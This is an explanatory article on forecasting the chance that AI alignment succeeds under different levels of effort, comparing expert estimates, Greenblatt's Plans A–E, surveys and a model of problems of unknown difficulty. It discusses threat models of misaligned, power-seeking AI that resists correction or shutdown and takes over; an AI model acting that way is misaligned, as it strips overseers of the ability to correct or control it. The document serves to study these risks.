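# Forecasting whether AI alignment will succeed under different allocations of resources

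## What is being estimated

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the narrow technical sense used in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the serious worry is about misaligned systems capable enough to stop people from correcting them or switching them off.

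People who fund, regulate or carry out alignment research would like to know how much additional work would improve the chance of success. For example, if a government doubled its spending, would the chance rise from 50% to 52%, or to 80%? No experiment can answer that. AI developers' own safety frameworks do not help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The only estimates available are probabilities given by experts, which are hard to use without knowing which event each expert had in mind and how much effort they assumed.

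### Several events under one name

"Alignment succeeds" can mean that AI systems do what their developers intend. It can also mean that there is no takeover before a given date, i.e. that AI systems do not gain lasting control against the wishes of the people who built or govern them. Some people use it more broadly to mean that the long-run future turns out well. These outcomes can occur together, but any one can happen without the others.

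*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss-of-control scenario, in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended ("rogue" AIs) become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some humans could, if they chose, get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. People *fail* if they lose Safety. They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep Safety, but cannot safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities. They *solve* it if they build the agents, can safely draw on those abilities, and achieve both Safety and Benefits.

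This standard is weaker than it sounds. In an earlier version of the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith points out that people could solve the problem even if their superintelligences did not share human values at all, as long as people controlled the systems and got the work they wanted. Many researchers would hesitate to call that alignment. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term "intent aligned" for an AI that is trying to do what a person wants, which it can do without sharing that person's values.

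Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee a good future. His Benefits condition requires only access to the benefits of superintelligence, so a totalitarian regime that misuses superintelligence could still meet it. One developer could also have solved the problem while another developer's rogue AI is already loose and about to take over. Carlsmith therefore lists stricter standards that a forecaster might have in mind. Near-term safety requires that no loss of control happens in, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences. Permanent safety requires that it never happens. Complete alignment requires AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. A forecaster could coherently give 60% to a solution in the weak sense, 40% to a solution followed by a few safe decades, and 5% to complete alignment (the numbers are invented). If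 she reported only one of these, her listeners could easily mistake it for another.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask whether humanity survives AI over a few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as not surviving. They do not count what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If rogue AIs seized every government and then let everyone live comfortably, alignment would have failed by Carlsmith's standard, but humanity would have survived by theirs.

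The definitions also differ on whether a slow handover of power to AIs counts as loss of control. Carlsmith excludes voluntary transfers of power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, a category taken from the International AI Safety Report, in which people delegate important decisions to AI under competitive pressure, or out of trust, until the decisions grow too complex for anyone to oversee. A question about loss of control by 2050 could therefore resolve yes or no for the same history, depending on which definition it uses.

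### Why p(doom) is not one minus the chance of alignment

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. Catastrophe and misalignment can each occur without the other, so subtracting P(doom) from 100% does not give the probability that alignment succeeds.

Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They consider this sufficient but not necessary for control, since good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system. An aligned system can still do harm, because it serves its operators, who may be malicious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a person or group in charge of aligned AI far superior to humans would hold unparalleled power and could use it to subjugate everyone else.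 Misuse on that scale seems to require a fair degree of alignment, because operators cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably follow their goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats misuse, mistakes and "structural" risks separately from misalignment.

All the figures below are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the most capable systems will be developer-aligned. She puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% if they are and 30% if they are not.

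| Invented figures | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems aligned | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Systems misaligned | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

The chance that alignment fails is 40%, while p(doom) is 18%. The 22-point difference is the 28% chance that systems are misaligned but cause no catastrophe, minus the 6% chance that systems are aligned but are involved in a catastrophe. The two numbers would be equal only if those two probabilities were equal.

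The distinction matters for anyone deciding what to fund. If better research raised the chance of alignment from 60% to 80% and the forecaster's other two judgements stayed the same, the chance of misalignment would halve, but p(doom) would fall only from 18% to 14%. If the same research also made the systems easier to misuse, so that the risk of catastrophe given alignment rose from 10% to 15%, p(doom) would return to 18%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they also think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle.

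People who quote a p(doom) do not always count the same cells of such a table. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that this range combines the risk from the model itself with the risk from people, organisations and nation states. The chance that alignment succeeds therefore cannot be derived from it.

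Humanity might also never build the dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways for humanity to survive: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability, p(doom), is the product of their failure probabilities. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

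In the same model, alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding if powerful systems exist. The chance that humanity reaches that point and alignment then saves it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance of surviving by any route is 93.75%. Someone could quote any of these figures as "the chance that things go well with alignment", depending on how hopeful or gloomy they wanted to sound, so a forecast has to specify whether a future without powerful AI counts as a success, a failure or neither.

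### Which resources, and twice what?

An allocation is a stated amount and division of the resources used for alignment work, which include money, researchers, computing power and AI labour. Money pays for most of the others but is not interchangeable with them. Researchers take years to train, and computing power limits which experiments they can run on large models. AI labour, meaning research that AI systems carry out, could come to outweigh human research. Carlsmith places much of his hope in AIs safely helping to design the next generation of systems.

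Lead time is the time a leading developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up. It matters because making a system safe takes extra time and other resources, which researchers call the alignment tax. Under Carlsmith's definition, this tax must be low enough that no loss of control results given the actual competition, but it need not be close to zero. A safety method that is adequate for a developer with a two-year lead could therefore be too slow for one with a two-month lead.

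Political will, the readiness of governments and the public to impose rules or delays, is harder to count and may matter as much as any of these. Gains in the other resources can also reduce it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster never happens, people are not alarmed and AI is not banned, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They concede that the size of this effect is difficult to estimate, and they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Still, such trade-offs make it hard to add up "effort" as a single quantity.

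"Twice the resources" can mean several things. A hypothetical field of 500 alignment researchers that grows by 20% a year will have about 1,040 in four years without any intervention. "Twice as many researchers in four years" could therefore mean twice today's number, which is roughly what would happen anyway, or twice the number otherwise expected, which is about 2,070. Doubling the headcount today and then letting it grow is a third scenario, because the extra researchers have four more years in which to work. None of these scenarios specifies how much computing power the researchers get or how fast the systems they study improve. Unless the question specifies the resource, the date and the baseline, two forecasters can give different answers simply because they interpreted it differently.

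A single word in a question can introduce a baseline. The organisers of a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from a large survey of AI researchers and added "unimpeded" in parentheses, which presumably means that nobody intervenes. The audience's median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. It is unclear how much of that gap the word explains, because the paper also lists a self-selected audience, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress among the likely causes.

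### Credences, and how to score them

The numbers in these forecasts are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A credence of 70% in alignment success describes the forecaster's state of mind, given what she knows. Some graded judgments are not credences. For example, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on the experimental evidence, but they state that they use the phrase to grade the strength and direction of that evidence, not to estimate a probability.

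It often helps to restate a credence as odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4 and 90% is odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for 50%, about 1.39 for 80% and about 2.20 for 90%. Log-odds are useful because under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, new evidence *multiplies* the odds and so adds to the log-odds. Suppose that an experimental result is twice as likely in a world where alignment will succeed as in one where it will fail. The result doubles everyone's odds, moving someone at 10% to about 18%, someone at 50% to about 67% and someone at 90% to about 95%. Each of these shifts adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. Two experts can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still report very different increases in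 percentage points.

Comparing a forecaster's credences with what happened shows whether they deserve attention. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In an invented record of ten yes-or-no forecasts, the forecaster gave a 90% probability to five events, three of which happened, and 20% to the other five, one of which happened.

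| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.45 |

Her Brier score is 2.45 / 10 = 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 she would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Two confident but wrong forecasts account for most of that score. If she had said 60% for the first five events, she would have scored 0.20.

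A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the table, her 20% forecasts came true 20% of the time, but her 90% forecasts came true only 60% of the time. This looks like overconfidence, but it may be bad luck. If each of those five events really had an independent 90% chance, three or fewer would still happen about 8% of the time, so ten forecasts are too few to show that she is overconfident. Calibration is also only one part of forecasting skill. Someone who had said 40% for all ten events would have been perfectly calibrated on this record without distinguishing the likely events from the unlikely ones.

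### Three obstacles

These methods do not work directly on alignment, because there will be at most one outcome for whether the first superhuman systems are aligned. A forecaster who gives success a 70% chance would score 0.09 if alignment succeeded and 0.49 if it failed, but neither score would reveal much about her calibration. Some kinds of failure would leave nobody to score the forecast. Other methods can score a forecast without its outcome, but they measure something other than whether it came true.

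Most strategies will also never be tried. The world will settle on one allocation, and if it spends a certain sum, nobody will observe what ten times that sum would have done. Forecasters can't estimate the effect of the larger sum just by imagining a future in which it is spent, because that future might well differ in other ways. For example, people might have spent more because something had frightened them.

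The definition of loss of control remains in dispute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews existing accounts and objects that they never define control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two official definitions side by side. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A model that its engineers could not shut down for one afternoon would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

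Experts' answers also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey of AI researchers that the Harvard organisers borrowed from, put differently worded questions to different respondents. The median answer was a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is one way the first can happen, so it cannot be more probable.

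## Estimates that exist for different levels of effort

Many people have given a probability that AI will go badly, but hardly anyone has given a separate probability for each of several levels of effort, which a funder would need. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is an exception. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works mostly on reducing the risk of an AI takeover. A few other people have given a single number and said how much effort it assumes, or have answered a survey question that takes some level of effort for granted.

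### Risk under five levels of political will

Greenblatt's plans differ in how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, and so in how much lead time people have for safety work.

| Plan | Political will | Time and resources for safety | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
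| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety during the lead |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky" |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little institutional support | A limited share of computing power | Get research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
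| E | Almost none | Almost no dedicated effort | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the best of these situations, and 75% under Plan E, the worst. If alignment success means that no takeover happens, its chance is 93% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E. The odds of takeover rise from about 0.075 to 3, a forty-fold difference. Shifting someone's odds that much through evidence alone would take more than five independent experimental results, each twice as likely in a world headed for takeover as in a safe one.

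Several things change at once between the plans, so it is harder to say what produces the difference in risk. Under Plan A people have more time, governments cooperate, investment is larger and AI advances more slowly. The ten years of Plan A are between 13 and 60 times the lead in Plan C, but dividing the fall in risk by the extra months would not give the value of a month, because the other changes may also reduce risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article on the state of the field, quotes Greenblatt as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". In economics, elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%, but political will has no unit, so his remark is qualitative. A world that manages to cooperate on Plan A also probably differs from ours in other ways that make it safer, so the plan may not cause all of the fall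 in risk.

In July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project released a second "Plan A", titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described what they expected to happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the new one "isn't another prediction" but a wish list. A wish list does not imply any probability that governments will follow it, or that it will work if they do. Greenblatt's 7% applies to his own Plan A, not to this one.

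### From the plans to one number

An overall risk of takeover follows from the plans if one also knows how likely each plan is. It is the average of the risks, weighted by those probabilities:

P(takeover) = Σ P(plan) × P(takeover | plan)

Greenblatt also gave overall estimates of p(doom) around the middle of 2025, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Shlegeris. He put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the probability of anything going catastrophically wrong at about 50%. The second figure includes the first, as well as outcomes such as an authoritarian seizing power.

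If the 35% and the risk estimates for the plans describe the same event, together they limit how likely Plans A and E can be. Suppose no situation is safer than Plan A or more dangerous than Plan E. Then Plan E can have a probability of at most 41%, because at that point the overall risk already reaches 35% even if every other future carries only Plan A's 7% risk. By the same reasoning, Plan A can have a probability of at most 59%. These limits are loose and allow many different beliefs about how likely each plan is.

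The table below shows one such set of beliefs. The risks under Plans A and E are Greenblatt's. The other numbers are invented, chosen to bring the total to about 35%.

| Plan | Chance of the plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% (invented) | 7% | 0.70 points |
| B | 20% (invented) | 15% (invented) | 3.00 points |
| C | 25% (invented) | 25% (invented) | 6.25 points |
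| D | 30% (invented) | 50% (invented) | 15.00 points |
| E | 15% (invented) | 75% | 11.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | 36.20 points |

Suppose that a campaign to persuade the leaders of AI companies moves 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C. The overall risk falls by 0.10 × (50% − 25%), or 2.5 points, from 36.2% to 33.7%. For a shift of this size, the gain depends only on the difference in risk between the two plans, not on how likely either plan was to begin with. If risk rises with each step from Plan A to Plan E, the gain can't exceed 6.8 points, whatever the middle figures are, because the risks under Plans A and E (7% and 75%) differ by 68 points.

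By contrast, the value of research that makes a plan safer depends on how likely the plan is. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, would lower the overall risk by 3 percentage points. Cutting the risk under Plan A by a fifth would lower the overall risk by only 0.14 points, because Plan A is unlikely in this example and already fairly safe. Numbers like these support Greenblatt's conclusions that efforts should mainly go towards Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal.

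Most published probabilities of catastrophe are single figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the forecaster thinks effort matters. Someone who believed the risk was 36% under every plan would report the same p(doom) as someone whose estimates differed by plan but averaged 36%, yet the first person would see no point in moving the world from one plan to another.

### How much of the risk comes from too little research

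In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about alignment, asked about this directly. He sent two questions to roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university groups, and 44 answered. The results are mainly of historical interest now, since they predate ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have asked quite the same thing since.

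In both questions, Bensinger asked for the chance that the future will be "drastically" less valuable than it might have been. In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. In the misalignment question, the cause was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median answer was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

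In a note to the question, Bensinger set a very high standard for "enough" research. He suggested imagining that ten thousand top researchers, well managed and running as computer emulations of human brains, work on technical safety for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI, with nothing else about the world changed. That is two million researcher-years. The 20% is therefore roughly the chance that the future goes badly wrong when this much research would have prevented that.

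Read this way, the answer to the research question measures how much of the risk research could remove, rather than the total risk. An optimist who sees a 5% chance of disaster and thinks research could prevent all of it would answer 5%. A pessimist who sees a 95% chance, and thinks even two million researcher-years would only bring it down to 90%, would also answer 5%. One respondent came fairly close to the pessimist's pattern, answering 20% to the research question and 90% to the misalignment question. The respondent explained that technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that people would need to make major efforts on a much broader set of things.

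Comments in the raw data make it clear that respondents were not all answering the same question, so subtracting one answer from the other does not give a reliable estimate of the misalignment risk that would remain after all that research. Of the 43 respondents who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher figure for misalignment than for the lack of research, nine gave the same figure for both and five gave a lower one. The median difference is only 5 points, which, taken at face value, would mean that respondents were remarkably optimistic about what research can do.

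A respondent at OpenAI gave 15% to the research question and 30% to the misalignment question. This person had imagined ten thousand researchers giving a blueprint to whoever builds the AI, who might not follow it. If the researchers built the system themselves, the respondent said, the first answer would roughly double, to about the same as the second. The answer therefore depended on whether research includes putting the results into practice. Another respondent, who counted failures to apply the research, gave 68% and 63%. A third, who left out work on deployment, gave 20% and 50%.

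Respondents also disagreed about what else would be different in a world that did this much research. One noted that a civilisation that stopped to do it would have to be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and that this slack alone would remove most of the risk. Another thought that such a world would also do far more work on governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to treat this "confounder". Someone else supposed that the effort might even fix coordination failures that have little to do with alignment, including nuclear war, and so gave a higher answer to the research question (10%) than to the misalignment question (5%). A respondent at MIRI said they had pictured an effort that was "much better", not an ideal one.

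People also interpreted the word "drastically" differently. Bensinger was inclined to count the loss of a tenth of everything humanity could achieve, while some readers thought the word implied losing most of it. Several respondents warned that their numbers were unstable. The one who gave 68% said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move the answer by tens of percentage points.

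The overall mean also depended on who replied. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question, against about 21% for those at OpenAI. More replies from one organisation would have moved the overall mean by several points. Bensinger also acknowledged that some respondents might have adjusted their answers because they knew his views.

### Whether more resources should go to misalignment

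In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed their guests more directly about the use of resources. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication.

The first question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question doesn't mention AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind. It also doesn't specify a level of effort, so each respondent presumably averaged over whatever they expected people to do.

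The organisers then asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, the mean was −0.14. This is a small effect, equivalent to about eight of the 59 respondents choosing "less" and the rest choosing no change. The mean for takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, was +0.78.

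These answers don't necessarily mean that the respondents see little benefit in further work on misalignment. The question was about the margin, meaning the effect of a small change from the present amount. Someone can believe that another million dollars would lower the risk of misalignment and still want to spend it on something else that would do more good. A commenter on the published results also pointed out that people seem to have understood the question in two ways. Some may have felt free to ask for growth everywhere, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one problem means less for another. Someone who thinks every area needs more money could answer +1 for misalignment under the first reading and 0 or −1 under the second, with the same beliefs about AI.

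The same commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had given them memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more attention to takeovers by humans. He thought the resulting agreement among leaders of the field only looked independent. One of the organisers accepted part of this, but replied that many guests had thought about these questions well before, and had likely filled in the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter listed groups who approach the risk differently, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. A guest thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

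The mean of −0.14 also combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned quite strongly towards fewer. People who expect to have more time may feel that the work can wait, so the difference may have little to do with how tractable they think the problem is.

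The word "resources" is also vague, since it covers both funding and talent. In their memos for the meeting, guests broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not funding, currently limits the field. If they're right, extra money would buy less safety than one might expect from a question about resources in general, at least until more people have the necessary skills. When respondents could name up to three of 14 fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. It came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy.

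### If nobody did much more

Another approach is to assume a low level of effort and estimate how likely things are to go well anyway. The best-known estimate is from Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, whom the research group AI Impacts interviewed on 6 August 2019. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asks for the probability that things go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah says 80 to 90%, then worries that 90% sounds far too confident about a future nobody can predict, but decides it still feels more like 90%.

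Rohin Shah's 90% estimate has been reported for events of different breadth, from avoiding one route to human extinction to AI being safe altogether. In its summary of the interview, AI Impacts gives a 90% chance that advanced AI systems will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even if current longtermists make no additional effort. Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the distant future, and many of them work on AI risk. AI Impacts also calls the figure extremely rough and notes that it leaves out the opinions of other researchers. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened the claim to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. About five months after the interview, Shah wrote in his newsletter that there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential risk without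 additional intervention by longtermists.

Shah used "without additional intervention" to mean that longtermists would do nothing more. He was optimistic largely because he expected AI researchers in general to notice problems as systems improved gradually, and to fix them properly instead of patching over them. He also thought companies would be careful because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. His 90% estimate therefore already assumes a good deal of safety work, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody did any.

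Shah's estimate of a 10% total risk depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, although he trusted this number less because he found such a world hard to picture. If both figures refer to the same kind of disaster, they imply that he gave such a jump a probability of at most one in seven (10% divided by 70%).

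Paul Christiano spoke to the same group a week later, on 13 August 2019, and is one of the very few people besides Greenblatt to have given separate estimates for two levels of effort. By Shah's account, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. Several readers of Shah's newsletter objected that a loss of expected value isn't a probability, so these figures don't imply that effort would halve the probability of failure. Christiano had reasoned partly from the view, reported in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that any given problem is unlikely to reduce the future's expected value by as much as 10%.

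An invented example shows how much the share of expected value lost to AI risk can differ from the probability of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we live in a robust world, whose future is worth 100 if AI goes well and where AI fails only 2% of the time. Otherwise we live in a fragile world, whose future is worth only 10 if AI goes well and where AI fails 80% of the time. Failure destroys all the value. The probability of failure is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 80%, or 41%. AI risk lowers the expected value from 55 to 50, a loss of about 9%. The loss is much smaller than the probability of failure because most failures happen in worlds where there was less to lose. Anyone who converts Christiano's 10% and 5% into probabilities of alignment success has to assume that the chance of failure is unrelated to how much value is at stake.

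Others have described low effort carefully without giving a numerical estimate. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* considers a future in which the communities working on misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. It gives a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover even then. This describes an allocation better than most estimates do, since it specifies what happens to the field and its results, but "nontrivial" could mean 10% or 60%.

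Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trustworthy AI systems to supervise stronger ones. His revision lowers the odds of extinction by a factor of between 8 and 19.

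His view might have changed by more than the difference between the two estimates. The new, much lower estimate clearly assumes no further progress. If the old one was an ordinary forecast, in which he expected some progress, then he would have put the risk without progress even higher at the time. If both estimates assume no further progress, they can be compared directly.

Researchers who have seen the same models disagree about how much alignment work remains. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt said that a lot starts to break down once they are. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He gave no probability, but his decision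 suggests that he expects extra work of that kind to change the outcome very little.

### Which figures can be compared

| Estimate | What it measures | Effort assumed | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | Plan A; Plan E | 7%; 75% |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt, mid-2025 | Takeover by misaligned AI | Whatever people end up doing | About 35% |
| Christiano, August 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk | No concerted longtermist effort; concerted effort | 10%; 5% |
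| Shah, August 2019 | No extinction from AI optimising against humans | Nothing more from longtermists | About 90% |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Bensinger's research question, May 2021 | Future drastically worse for lack of research | Actual research compared with a vast effort | Median 20% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Whatever people end up doing | Median 25% |

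Comparisons within a row are the safest. Greenblatt gave his 7% and 75% estimates at the same time and for the same event, so the difference between them reflects what he thinks about effort, although several resources change together. The same is true of Christiano's pair, if it is read as a statement about value.

Estimates in different rows can sometimes be converted to the same event. Plan E and Dalrymple's estimate both describe a world with little further effort, but Plan E's 75% is a risk of takeover and Dalrymple's 5–8% is a risk of extinction. Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. If that holds under Plan E, his risk of extinction there is about 19%, which is two to four times Dalrymple's figure instead of about ten. The rest of the gap could come from different meanings of "little effort". Dalrymple assumes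 that alignment methods stop improving, but companies could still use the methods they have. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort. Someone could accept both numbers if they thought that today's methods were nearly good enough, but only when developers took the trouble to apply them.

Shah's and Dalrymple's figures are closer to each other, at about 10% and 5–8% for extinction. But the estimates were made more than six years apart, and Shah considered only AI systems that work against people. He also assumed that mainstream researchers would do future safety work, which Dalrymple's assumption rules out.

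The two surveys can't be compared because they asked different people about different outcomes. Bensinger's 30% in 2021 was for misalignment making the future far worse than it could have been, which is a much broader outcome than extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, the subject of the Summit's 25% in 2026. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people had become more hopeful. Almost none of the estimates in this section comes with an amount of money or a number of people. Bensinger did give a headcount, but it was ten thousand researchers working for two centuries.

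## From resources to a probability

Greenblatt's figures for Plans A and E give the risk of a takeover at two extremes, but a funder choosing a budget needs to know the risk in between. A response curve gives the probability of success at each level of effort. Nobody can measure one for alignment, because people get only one attempt. The existing curves come from models, and their builders have to assume how hard the problem is or how much money helps.

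### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that a problem has a threshold D, its difficulty. People solve the problem completely once their cumulative effort R reaches D, and achieve nothing before that. If they knew D, the response curve would be a single step from 0 to 100%. Since they don't, the chance of success is the chance that the threshold lies within the effort spent:

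P(success) = P(D ≤ R) = F(R)

The model is meant for one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well.

The shape of F depends on what someone believes about D. A person with very little idea might think that D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithm of D is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln a and ln b. Here a is the smallest effort that could be enough and b is the largest that could be necessary. The chance of success is the share of this interval that lies below ln R:

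F(R) = (ln R − ln a) / (ln b − ln a) = ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

Doubling R adds ln 2 to the numerator, so each doubling between a and b raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(b/a).

Suppose a is 1,000 researcher-years and b is 1,000,000 (both invented). Then ln(b/a) is about 6.91, and each doubling adds 0.69 / 6.91, or 10 percentage points. An effort of 10,000 researcher-years has a 33% chance of being enough.

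If people have spent 10,000 researcher-years and know they have failed, they can rule out the lowest third of the range. The remaining two thirds then hold all of the probability, so the next doubling adds 10 / 0.667, or 15 percentage points.

| Cumulative researcher-years | Chance of success, judged at the start | Chance of success, given failure at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 43% | 15% |
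| 100,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

Cotton-Barratt makes this revision only for problems where people would recognise a solution if they had one. That is doubtful for alignment, because a method that works on today's systems may not work on superhuman ones. Researchers who can't tell whether the first 10,000 researcher-years were enough should keep the 33% estimate and expect the next doubling to add 10 percentage points. With the same initial beliefs about difficulty, one person could therefore put the chance of success by 20,000 researcher-years at 43% and another at 15%, because the second is sure that the first 10,000 didn't solve the problem.

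The flat distribution is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects real beliefs to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and in his example the flat version is wrong by little more than a factor of two over the central range. It is least realistic at the ends, since it implies that success is impossible below a and certain at b.

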